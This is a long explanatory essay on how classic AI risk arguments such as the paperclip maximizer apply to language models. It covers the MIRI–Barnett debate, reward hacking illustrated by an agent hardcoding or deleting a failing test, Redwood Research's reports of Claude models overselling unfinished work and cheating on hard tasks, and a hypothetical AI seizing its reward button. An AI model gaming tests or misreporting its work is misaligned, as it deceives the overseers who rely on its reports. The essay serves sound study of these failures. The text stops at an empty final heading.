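# How the paperclip maximizer and other classic AI risk arguments fared against language models

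## The paperclip maximizer and other teaching examples

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence (AI), far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It eventually turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and the means of making them. Writers on AI risk have used the story since 2003 to explain how a very capable machine could be disastrous without being malicious. They have also used similar stories about a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded, an enchanted broom that floods a room, and a galaxy covered with tiny smiling faces.

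The stories illustrated an argument about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of them date from before anyone knew how to build a general-purpose AI system, and they often pictured a program with a goal written into it. The general-purpose systems that arrived in the 2020s were language models. Companies train these models on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them with feedback. Whether the argument applies to language models depends on which part of it is meant, and people who disagree about the paperclip maximizer often mean different parts.

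### The stories in their original form

The paperclip example became known through *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which gives it two sentences. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was listing ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. One difference was that it need not have humanlike motives. He wrote that its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change this goal. Later in the paper, he described how well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, producing a machine that would start turning first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom concluded that humanity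 would run the least overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could then help against other dangers such as the military use of nanotechnology.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that limiting the number of paperclips would not solve the problem. He imagined an AI with the goal of making exactly one million. After making them it keeps working, because a careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has counted correctly. It recounts, inspects each clip, and builds more computers to check its own reasoning. If the machine scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected score equals its probability of having succeeded. Raising that probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is then worth any amount of effort, provided that nothing else affects the score.

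The smiling faces come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and co-founder of the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was criticizing a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build a superintelligence that recognizes happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness its reward. In a book chapter that Hibbard quoted in his rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk*, Yudkowsky asked whether such a system would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human. If it did, and had the power, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard indignantly replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions better than we do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky reprinted this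 objection in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*.

The genie and the broom are much older than AI. Yudkowsky's version of the genie, in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, is a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks the device to get her far away from the building's center. The gas main explodes and flings her body out. The broom comes from Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), which Disney adapted in *Fantasia* (1940). An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, does not know how to stop it, and chops it up, but the pieces keep fetching water. In a talk that MIRI published in 2017, its director Nate Soares gave the broom a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. The broom keeps pouring for the same reason that Bostrom's machine keeps counting, and flooding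 the workshop doesn't lower its score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had summed up the moral of both tales in 2014: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would misunderstand people so badly is a separate dispute.

### The argument behind the stories

The argument has five steps. Authors differ on how strongly to state each one, and few texts set out all five in sequence.

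1. Goals are independent of intelligence. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a machine does not become kind by becoming clever. Bostrom later named this claim the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip maximizer is the standard illustration, because it joins a pointless goal to an extremely able mind.
2. A capable AI pursues its goal consistently. It always picks the action with the highest expected score on one fixed measure of outcomes, which makes it a utility maximizer, and it protects that measure from change. The machine that recounts its million paperclips illustrates this step, and so does the broom.
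3. Most goals favor gaining power. Money, matter, computing hardware and freedom from shutdown help with nearly any project, so very different goals give an agent reason to take the same steps. This is instrumental convergence. The paperclip maximizer seizes the Earth out of no hostility at all; it needs the material.
4. People cannot state the right goal, or cannot instill it. The genie and the broom illustrate the trouble with stating a goal. The smiling faces illustrate the trouble with instilling one: the trainers know what they want and supply good examples, and the machine learns something else from them.
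5. The default outcome is therefore disaster. A machine that can get its way, and whose goal leaves out most of what people care about, will sacrifice those things whenever they compete with the goal. The paperclip story, taken from beginning to end, illustrates this conclusion.

Few people reject step 1 as a claim about what is possible. Bostrom defended it to Yudkowsky years before either of them wrote about paperclips. In a mailing-list exchange from December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) expected that whatever was objectively moral would bind superintelligent beings too. Bostrom answered that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he saw no level of intelligence above which this becomes impossible. Yudkowsky later fully accepted the point. He put orthogonality first in his own numbered statement of the argument and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the points he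 denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the point too full of jargon to judge. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Step 5 requires the further claim that harmful goals are likely by default, and the support for that claim has to come from step 4.

Step 2 can be stated exactly. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defined the agent's utility as the total number of seconds that all paperclips last, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* lasts for *tᵢ* seconds, then *U* = Σ *tᵢ*, and the agent takes the action *a* that maximizes the expected value E[*U* | *a*]. Yudkowsky did not require the agent to be all-knowing, only that it always prefer the action it expects to lead to more paperclips when it has evaluated the consequences of two actions.

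Bostrom argued that such an agent would have no reason to change its goal, because it would judge every option, including that change, by the goal it already has. An agent that wants X would not choose to become one that wants Y if that made X less likely. Later retellings usually drop his condition that the agent have "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". The argument need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence with this kind of goal structure so that a friendly goal would stay friendly. In 2003, then, step 2 was partly advice about design, not a prediction about every intelligent machine.

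For step 3, Yudkowsky coined the best-known line in this literature, to the effect that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. The goal does not have to be silly. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, gives two serious examples. A machine with the goal of eliminating cancer could vaporize everyone who might get it, and one with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might convert all available matter into computers. These examples are deduced from the definition of a maximizer, not drawn from experiments on real systems.

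The five steps also rest on an assumption about power. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well be unrivaled and able to thwart any attempt to interfere with it, and that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years. Without this assumption, a bad goal is a defect that people can notice and repair, at least for as long as they have more power than the AI. Bostrom also suggested that people could have the superintelligence itself work out what they meant by a request, so they would not have to get every word of the goal right in advance.

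### Two readings of the paperclip story

Step 4 covers two very different failures, and the paperclip story has come to stand for both. In the first, people give the AI a bad goal and it does what they told it to do. Researchers now call this a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training objective does not capture what people want. In the second, called a failure of inner alignment, people choose a sensible objective but training produces a system that pursues something else. Better wording or a better measure of what people value would help with outer alignment, but even a perfect measure is no use if the system never learns to pursue it.

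Bostrom's sentence about programmers who make a mistake in designing the goal system fits best under outer alignment. The popular version, in which somebody who runs a paperclip factory puts an AI in charge and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can, fits there even better.

Yudkowsky dislikes the version with a paperclip factory. In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (MIRI, 2018), he recalled answering someone who thought humans had no business constraining minds smarter than their own, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He told Harris he had worried that the AI would end up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. The paperclip stood for something worthless even on the most generous view of what might have value. Other people added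 the factory as they retold the story. Yudkowsky thought it misleading because the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, and the people there would not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips, make money, or end all war. He thought the hard part was the engineering needed to get any particular goal into the machine and keep it there.

Editors of the LessWrong wiki, which shares its entries with the Alignment Forum, eventually adopted Yudkowsky's account. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew out of his blogging, and the revision history of its *Paperclip Maximizer* entry records the change. An early version credited the idea to Bostrom's 2003 paper. Editors then renamed the subject "squiggle maximizer", after the molecular squiggles, and credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A further revision credited Yudkowsky alone, for a message to a mailing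 list. Editors also added a historical note, which at first stated that inner misalignment was the originally intended lesson and later said only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The Alignment Forum entry kept that wording in its April 2023 revision, along with Bostrom's phrase about paperclip manufacturing facilities, despite the new title.

Several LessWrong users objected to the change. One argued that the paperclip maximizer, as nearly everyone understands it, is a different idea from the squiggle maximizer, not an older name for it, and that their shared origin didn't justify replacing the common meaning. The same user complained that moving old posts under the new label removed a concept people had been discussing from the record. Another user found the paperclip story good for teaching beginners, and asked where anyone had argued that molecular squiggles are a more likely outcome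 than paperclips or anything else. Bostrom's paper also states the bad-goal version explicitly, so it is hard to treat that version as a later corruption.

The complaint about meaning seems right. A goal that people chose badly is a different problem from a goal that training produced by accident, and both are worth naming.

### The early mailing-list record

Old messages partly settle who used the paperclip example first. People who searched the archives of Extropians and SL4, two mailing lists on which futurists discussed AI, found no mention of paperclips before 11 March 2003, when Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he had in mind had any admirable qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July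 that year. He must have written it earlier, and he cited two of Yudkowsky's works in it without crediting anyone for the paperclips. On the public record, Yudkowsky used the word first, by a few months. We can't tell who thought of it first unless someone finds an even earlier message that Yudkowsky remembers writing, for which he offered $200 in 2023.

Yudkowsky's March 2003 message fits the occasion he described to Harris, because he seems to be answering someone inclined to admire a superior intelligence whatever it did. But the message does not contain the lesson he later attached to it, because he did not say where the goal came from. His sentence applies equally to an AI that someone told to make paperclips and one that acquired the goal by accident.

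Two other messages from those years help a little. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a May 2003 reply to Hibbard on SL4 and another list, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that the danger lay less in who chooses an AI's values than in builders getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI does not do what they expected. He did not mention paperclips. Getting the definitions wrong sounds like a failure of outer alignment, but an AI not doing what its builders expected could be a failure of either outer or inner alignment. Nobody was drawing that distinction in 2003, and the terms date from 2019. In February 2004, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". This is advice to someone choosing what to build, so if it favors either reading, it favors the one in which people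 picked the goal.

The best early support for the inner reading comes from a dispute about smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, reproduced long passages from both Yudkowsky's side and his own. Hibbard thought the scenario inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that the issue was which of the two the machine would count as good, since telling them apart is easy. He imagined a training set with three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve other items (dogs, cats, boats and a car) marked "minus". The machine later becomes superintelligent and meets new items, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. Whether the smiley faces belong with the smiles depends on the rule the machine learned from the training set, rather than on anything in the new items,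 and its trainers may not know that rule. He compared the case to an often-told and probably apocryphal story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

Hibbard replied that humans agree very widely about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for matching this agreement will match it. By then he had also given up the idea of training a system to recognize happiness once and then fixing what it had learned, and preferred one that kept learning.

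In 2006 Yudkowsky was clearly worried that training on good examples could leave a machine with a goal nobody intended. This makes his later account of the paperclips more believable, but the documents do not support the claim that the paperclip story originally expressed this worry and that others garbled it. The match with inner alignment is also imperfect. In Hibbard's design the learned classifier of smiles supplies the reward, so one could equally describe the failure as a bad objective that happened to be learned.

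### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and let a training procedure adjust them, rather than choosing the values themselves.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast amount of text, most of it written by humans, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the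 penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the network has to learn a great deal about what the text describes, including what people want, how they ask for it, and what they would be horrified to receive.

A pretrained model continues documents, so it may well respond to a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper. To make it useful, developers give it post-training, which starts with sample conversations that show the behavior they want. Human raters, or other models working from written principles, then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes actions more or less likely according to a numerical score. The model learns to portray a persona, a character with fairly stable traits, usually a helpful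 assistant.

Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer, writing a program that must pass its tests, or completing a long job on a computer with a definite end state. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so a human doesn't have to demonstrate the steps. This is the part of training most similar to what the classic authors had in mind, because it selects for whatever raises a score.

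Even so, the finished model differs from a program with a goal written into it. A programmer can find and change the lines of code that score a position in a traditional chess program, but a language model has no such lines. The reward is part of the training procedure, and normally nothing computes it when people use the model afterwards. Users give the model instructions in ordinary language each time they use it, and the same weights can produce a sonnet or a tax return. If the model has goals of its own, researchers have to infer them from its behavior or from patterns inside the network.

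In a 2004 message, Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip-making mind would be stable because, as it learns, its target stays constant and only its aim improves. When his correspondent doubted this, Yudkowsky guessed that the man had in mind a method "such as reinforcement on neural nets", which does not cleanly separate what a system knows from what it values. Two years later, in the exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that reinforcement learning, as he understood the term, was not adequate to produce intelligence. Developers later built language models from neural networks, partly using reinforcement learning. But Yudkowsky had also warned in a May 2003 message that people with enough computing power might "brute-force AI with no real understanding of it". Language models are closer to that description than to Bostrom's machine with its declared top goal, because their developers know the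 training procedure in detail but only partly understand what it has produced.

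## Whether machines would misread what people ask for

Modern chatbots seem to undermine the claim that people cannot state what they want more than any other part of the classic argument. A chatbot asked how to get an elderly parent out of a burning building gives sensible advice about the fire brigade, without needing to be told that the parent should come out alive. Many people concluded that the early writers had been wrong about how hard alignment is. The early writers replied that they had never claimed people cannot state what they want. The dispute has run since 2023, and most of the evidence comes from old essays and talks.

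### The difficulty as MIRI described it

The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a wish-granting device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome its owner specified occurs. The owner can also rank outcomes by giving each one a reset probability. If an outcome *o* would ordinarily have probability *p*(*o*), and the device resets time after it with probability *r*(*o*), then its final probability is proportional to *p*(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*)). For a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% on heads and 1% on tails, even odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. The owner in the story makes the reset probability fall as his mother gets farther from the center of the building, so the gas explosion gets a very low reset probability.

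In Yudkowsky's example, the device's owner can't tell it to rescue his mother, because it doesn't understand English. He has to hold up a photograph, let pattern-matching software pick out her body, and define how far she should be from the building. If he then rules out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky also asked how the owner would rank a rescue that left his mother badly burned, or one that killed the family dog. People can answer such questions as they come up, but writing down all the answers in advance would produce an enormous table of special cases. Yudkowsky thought the judgments behind the table had a finite but long description, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

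This claim is about the length of a description. In the essay, Yudkowsky did not discuss whether a machine might learn the description from examples, which is roughly how language models learned theirs.

Critics of such stories argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely know what its owner meant, so the owner could tell it to do that. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In his argument, programmers first write a goal into an early program, a "seed", which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The finished machine would understand human values better than its programmers do, but the seed would not, so it couldn't use an English instruction such as "do what we really mean". The programmers would have to turn the instruction into code themselves, with their own imperfect grasp of what they mean. By the time the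 machine could correct their mistakes, it would have no wish to, because it would care about the goal they wrote and not the intention behind it.

Soares put numbers on the same problem in his talk about the enchanted broom, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron. The apprentice's own score would also include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, +0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". Suppose that one careful trip to the well fills the cauldron with probability 0.999, while flooding the room raises this to 0.9999. The broom floods the room because that scores 0.0009 higher. On the apprentice's fuller score, the careful trip is worth about 1 and the flood about −9. The broom calculates correctly but still does something the apprentice would hate, because its score leaves out the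 harm of flooding.

Soares did not expect anyone to fill in the rest of the formula by hand. He thought a system might plausibly learn the concept of "value" the way other systems had learned to recognize cats in photographs. Programmers had found it hopeless to specify what a cat looks like, but not too hard to build a system that learns it. He said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the machine's search for actions used the result.

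### An objection from before chatbots

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that machine learning had already weakened the argument. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, he observed that engineers already trained systems to do things nobody could specify precisely, such as recognizing a face or flying a helicopter. Human preferences are also subtle and hard to write down, but he saw no reason why they should be uniquely difficult to learn. He also thought the stories had events in the wrong order, because they described a machine that becomes extremely capable before somebody gives it a goal, while in machine learning people start with a goal or a source of feedback and the system becomes more capable as it learns from that.

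In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel described an engineer who trains a house-cleaning robot in simulation, with a reward that goes up as the amount of dust goes down. The robot throws away valuable objects that happen to be dusty and rips open the couch cushions to reach the dust inside. Adding a rule about what to throw away doesn't help much, because nobody can write a line of code that captures which objects are trash. To get a usable product, the engineer needs some way for the robot to learn what people want in a clean house, for instance from their feedback or by watching them clean. Garfinkel concluded that work on giving machines the right goals is a bottleneck for making them useful at all. He therefore doubted that a superintelligent dust minimizer would arrive while people were still looking for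 the right goal to give it.

Garfinkel then asked how anyone would build a machine that takes English commands and reads them literally. If developers trained it on records of people carrying out requests, the records would show people using common sense. If they trained it on human feedback, they would presumably reward the common-sense reading. He made this argument in July 2020, and it fairly describes how companies went on to train chatbots. He deserves a good deal of credit for it, especially because he rejected the lazy objection that a brilliant machine could not, even in principle, want only paperclips.

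Garfinkel also acknowledged that his argument was weakest for tasks where mistakes are hard to notice. Anyone can see that a robot has torn up a couch, but faults in a city plan may take years to show. He described an "unhappy valley" in which training methods work well enough that people deploy a system but not well enough to give it quite the right goals, and nobody can tell that the goals are off.

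### Barnett's argument

In October 2023, LessWrong contributor Matthew Barnett posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People had been asking whether MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic now that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, followed directions and observed ordinary moral limits fairly well. Barnett thought they should become somewhat more optimistic. He first agreed with MIRI that its researchers had never said an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. His argument depends on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse.

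An ordinary person would put some value, *V*, on any given outcome. A system *understands* human values if it could predict *V*. That alone may not help anyone, because the system might lie about its predictions or withhold them. People have solved *value identification* if they have a function, *V̂*, that is close to *V* and that they can use by describing an outcome and getting back an honest rating. A system *cares* about human values if something like *V̂* governs what it does.

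Barnett then argued that MIRI had presented value identification as a hard problem in its own right. Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts, listed the complexity of human values as a central foreseen difficulty of value identification. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In the broom talk, he said the serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct". Barnett pointed out that an employee can let you down either because your instructions don't express what you want or because the employee doesn't want to follow them. As far as he could find, MIRI had expected both problems from AI.

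Barnett next claimed that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended, even when their literal words meant something else. A person could therefore describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good. He did not consider value identification completely solved, but he thought GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as a human. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

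A defender of MIRI could reply that the function always needed far better judgment than a human's. Barnett thought this raised the standard retroactively. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote about "all the judgments you would make", meaning judgments that an ordinary brain already contains. Much later, he insisted that by alignment he meant an AI that would very probably not kill everyone, rather than a perfect one.

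Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make an AI care. But he believed that a usable *V̂* would help with that too, as he explained more clearly in 2024. Developers could point to this function in a few words, however complicated it is inside. They would then have to get an AI to care about the function's output, rather than about something enormously complicated.

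### The replies from MIRI

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said the essay was about the complexity of human values, which matters because it affects what one would have to get an AI to *want*. He added that the essay's example was not about an AI.

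Barnett could not tell whether the note was meant for him. He replied underneath it that he had never attributed that view to MIRI, and restated his claim about value identification. Yudkowsky then responded to that claim. He allowed that a perfect device for rating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but said they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. He also said that a function can't be connected directly to an AI, because something physical has to embody it. If that is a person pressing a button, he argued, an AI that investigates what really controls the button will discover that it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors would stay in control. He argued that checking work tends to be easier than doing it, and that people could use other AI tools to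 help check.

Soares had a reply on record before Barnett wrote. He had long said that the "lion's share" of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing where to point it. He later explained that he expected the first artificial minds to be a tangle of mechanisms with no clearly separate goal, which would make them harder to aim. He also conceded that one possible support for the pessimistic argument would not hold in every case. This was the idea that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI that grew from a simple seed with little exposure to people.

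Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict AI would achieve GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels" of language ability so early, before it could match humans in general scientific ability, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

Probably the best argument for MIRI's view came from a LessWrong commenter who set out to explain it. The commenter argued that an AI's answers to moral questions are not the same thing as human values, and that the difference matters more the harder something searches for high ratings. Suppose *V̂* badly overrates one outcome in a thousand. A person who consults it a few times a day will rarely notice. A powerful optimizer that examines a million possible outcomes will find about a thousand of these errors, and since it picks the highest-rated outcome, it may well pick one of them. On this view, a function could match human judgment on ordinary questions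 and still be a terrible thing to maximize. Another commenter compared Barnett's function to a perfect list of the genes a cell ought to have, in the hands of a biologist who can't edit genes.

### Who claimed what, and who revised it

Chatbots' ability to understand people does not refute MIRI's position on understanding, because MIRI did not claim that a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand them. Bensinger stated in 2013 that it would understand them. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 warned that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still need its builders to make it pursue them. Yudkowsky had taken the same view in the smiley-face dispute of 2006.

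Later uses of the example encouraged this misreading, though. *Value is complex and fragile*, an online introduction to AI risk from 2012, described an advanced AI as more like an Outcome Pump than a super-butler. It said that a mind that had not evolved alongside ours would lack our common sense and "wouldn't know what not to do". So the example may not have been about an AI in 2007, but the introduction used it as one five years later, and its wording suggests that the AI would fail to understand what people want rather than understand and not care. Rational Animations released *The hidden complexity of wishes*, its film of the essay, in 2023, eight days before Barnett's post. The film's summary presented the story as an illustration of why specifying our values to a powerful optimizer is "far harder than it seems".

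Barnett has the stronger historical argument on value identification. MIRI's writers treated it as a separate, unsolved problem. The Arbital page described an ideal function that would deliver our true notion of value, and stated that as of 2017 no formal proposal for learning such a function had survived criticism. By 2023 anyone with an internet connection could describe a situation to a language model in plain English and get a decent moral assessment of it. That was real progress on a problem MIRI had called hard, and it came from training a network to predict text, without a formal theory of value.

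Barnett's evidence does not cover the full problem described on the Arbital page. The ideal function there takes a complete physical description of the universe as its input, whereas GPT-4 took a few paragraphs by a writer who had already decided which facts were worth mentioning. Soares's comparison with cats makes clear that MIRI did not think the problem was hopeless. It seems that MIRI expected value identification to be difficult, thought some kind of learning would be the way to do it, and did not foresee how soon ordinary machine learning would provide a rough version.

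MIRI was most clearly wrong about timing. In 2010 a commenter remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line. If it were true, an AI that could follow an instruction would already be almost too powerful to correct, and Bensinger's argument about the seed would hold. Instead, language models could follow complicated instructions for years while they remained weak enough for developers to retrain them at will. Developers now use that ability in training by having models grade other models' answers. Bensinger's warning that nobody can ask a superintelligence how to build its own seed is still true, but developers have been able to ask weaker models for help.

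Bensinger acknowledged the mistake about timing, and Soares gave up part of one supporting argument. Yudkowsky conceded nothing about value identification in his exchange with Barnett, and in his note of May 2024 he answered a cruder charge than the one Barnett had made. He fairly objected that Barnett had called the wish story a case of outer alignment, a term other people invented years after he wrote the story. But whatever the label, it does describe somebody failing to specify what he wants. Barnett admitted a year later that his careless language had made the post easy to misread. He has since become a more thorough opponent of MIRI. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues against a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, the three wrote, "tell us that our work will destroy the world". Barnett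 therefore has a stake in the wider debate, but that doesn't change what the old documents contain.

An AI that can rate outcomes well may or may not care about those ratings, depending on how training shapes its goals. A badly specified objective can do harm even if we don't know whether the AI cares about its ratings.

### Reward hacking

Language models rarely misread a request the way the Outcome Pump did. But developers still have to write a scoring rule for reinforcement learning, and that rule can leave things out, as the broom's did. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task.

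In a simple example, a program that should report whether a year is a leap year answers yes whenever the year is divisible by 4. That is wrong for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A developer gives an AI agent the program and three automatic tests, for the years 1900, 2000 and 2023. The 1900 test fails, and the developer asks the agent to fix the bug. The training score is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise.

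The agent could add the rule about centuries. All three tests would pass, and the program would also be right about 2100. Or it could add a single line:

`if year == 1900: return False`

All three tests pass again, for a score of 1, but the program still gives the wrong answer for 2100, 2200 and 2300. The agent could also get that score by deleting the failing test, if it has permission to edit that file, so the score alone can't distinguish these solutions.

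The real repair is easy here, so a good model would make it, but cheating becomes a bigger problem as tasks get harder. If a model made 100 attempts at a much harder bug, 5 might repair the program, 20 might pass the tests by some trick, and 75 might fail. Training would strengthen whatever led to the 25 attempts that passed, and 20 of those cheated, even though all 100 began from the same clear English request. For the leap-year program, the developer can add a test for 2100, and a handful of extra tests would be enough. But no set of tests covers a research report or a plan for a new product, so a person or another model has to read the result and score it by how good it looks.

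This is a specification failure like those in the classic stories, because the objective omits something people care about and the system exploits the omission. But here the user's request is adequate and the model can interpret it. The omission is in the formula used to score the model during training, which the user never sees and which still influences the model's habits long after training ends.

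### Models that seek to appear successful

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes working with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It reports that on long and difficult jobs the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. The complaint has little to do with the models misunderstanding what they were asked to do.

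In one case the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote new asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. In its report the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it answered no. When told explicitly to remove the old versions, it did only part of the job and again failed to mention the rest.

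When the researcher asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model would typically admit at once that it had not. This makes it unlikely that the model had misread the instructions. Redwood Research was unsure how aware the model had been of the shortfall before being asked, and suspected something more like motivated reasoning than a deliberate lie. In another setup, software kept the model working until it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The model sometimes printed this statement when it was false.

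On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated outright well over 50% of the time. These tasks were very hard, no program could grade them cleanly, and cheating closely resembled something the model had good reason to do. For example, an agent building a software exploit may sensibly simulate one part of the attack while it works on another. Models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a full success. Spelling out exactly what counted as cheating often prevented the worst of this, but models still overstated their results in milder ways.

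Redwood also cited a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that the researcher had not used. On impossible tasks, it hacked the reward about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, and earlier models had done so at a similar rate. Impossible tasks are a useful test because they have no honest solution, so any apparent success must be a trick. The two percentages measure different things and don't show that one model is better behaved than the other. But the 20% figure is more relevant to the dispute about wishes, because the users had plainly stated the missing condition and the model still sometimes violated it.

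The 50% figure comes from one person, who deliberately gave the models work at the edge of their ability, often with no human supervision for long stretches. That person did not know how far the result would apply to other tasks. People who work closely with a model on ordinary programming should see much less of this behavior. It is also hard to tell dishonesty from incompetence when a model fails to mention a flaw. Anthropic's own reports described the same models as well aligned. Redwood attributed the difference partly to its own unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic having tuned the models to Anthropic's measures.

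Redwood calls the behavior "apparent-success-seeking". It proposes that graders in training rewarded work that looked good on tasks they could not check properly. That is an inference from how the models behave, since Redwood did not see the training, but it explains why the problems cluster where checking is hardest. Redwood found no sign of a single hidden goal or of intentional sabotage, and expected much of the problem to be temporary. It gave about a 70% chance that within a year these exact behaviors would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would almost vanish. It thought similar behavior very likely to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what a good answer is. City planning, Garfinkel's example from 2020, seems to be such a task.

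Some of Redwood's observations bear directly on Barnett's proposal to ask a model whether an outcome is good. The researcher regularly had one AI review another's work. When told to distrust the existing write-up, the reviewer was reasonably accurate in straightforward cases. In harder cases it sometimes believed the write-up anyway, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Runs that cheated could accomplish less and still look better to the reviewer. A rating function with sound values may therefore still give the wrong rating, because the system under review also supplies the description of what it did. Yudkowsky's drugged supervisor is a more extreme example of the same weakness. Barnett had argued that checking is easier than doing, which is true for a leap-year program, but the reviewer's mistakes suggest it may not be true for harder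 work.

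## Where an AI system's goals come from

A system that rates outcomes well may still not act on its ratings, so it matters how training gives it goals. The oldest answer is that the goal will be close to a random draw from all possible goals. Another is that a system trained by reinforcement learning will seek reward. The most recent is that language models take on the goals of the people and characters in their training text. These answers predict different failures. A randomly drawn goal would probably be worthless to us, a reward seeker would try to get high marks from whoever is grading it, and a model that copies characters could copy a bad one.

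### Goals as a draw from a vast space

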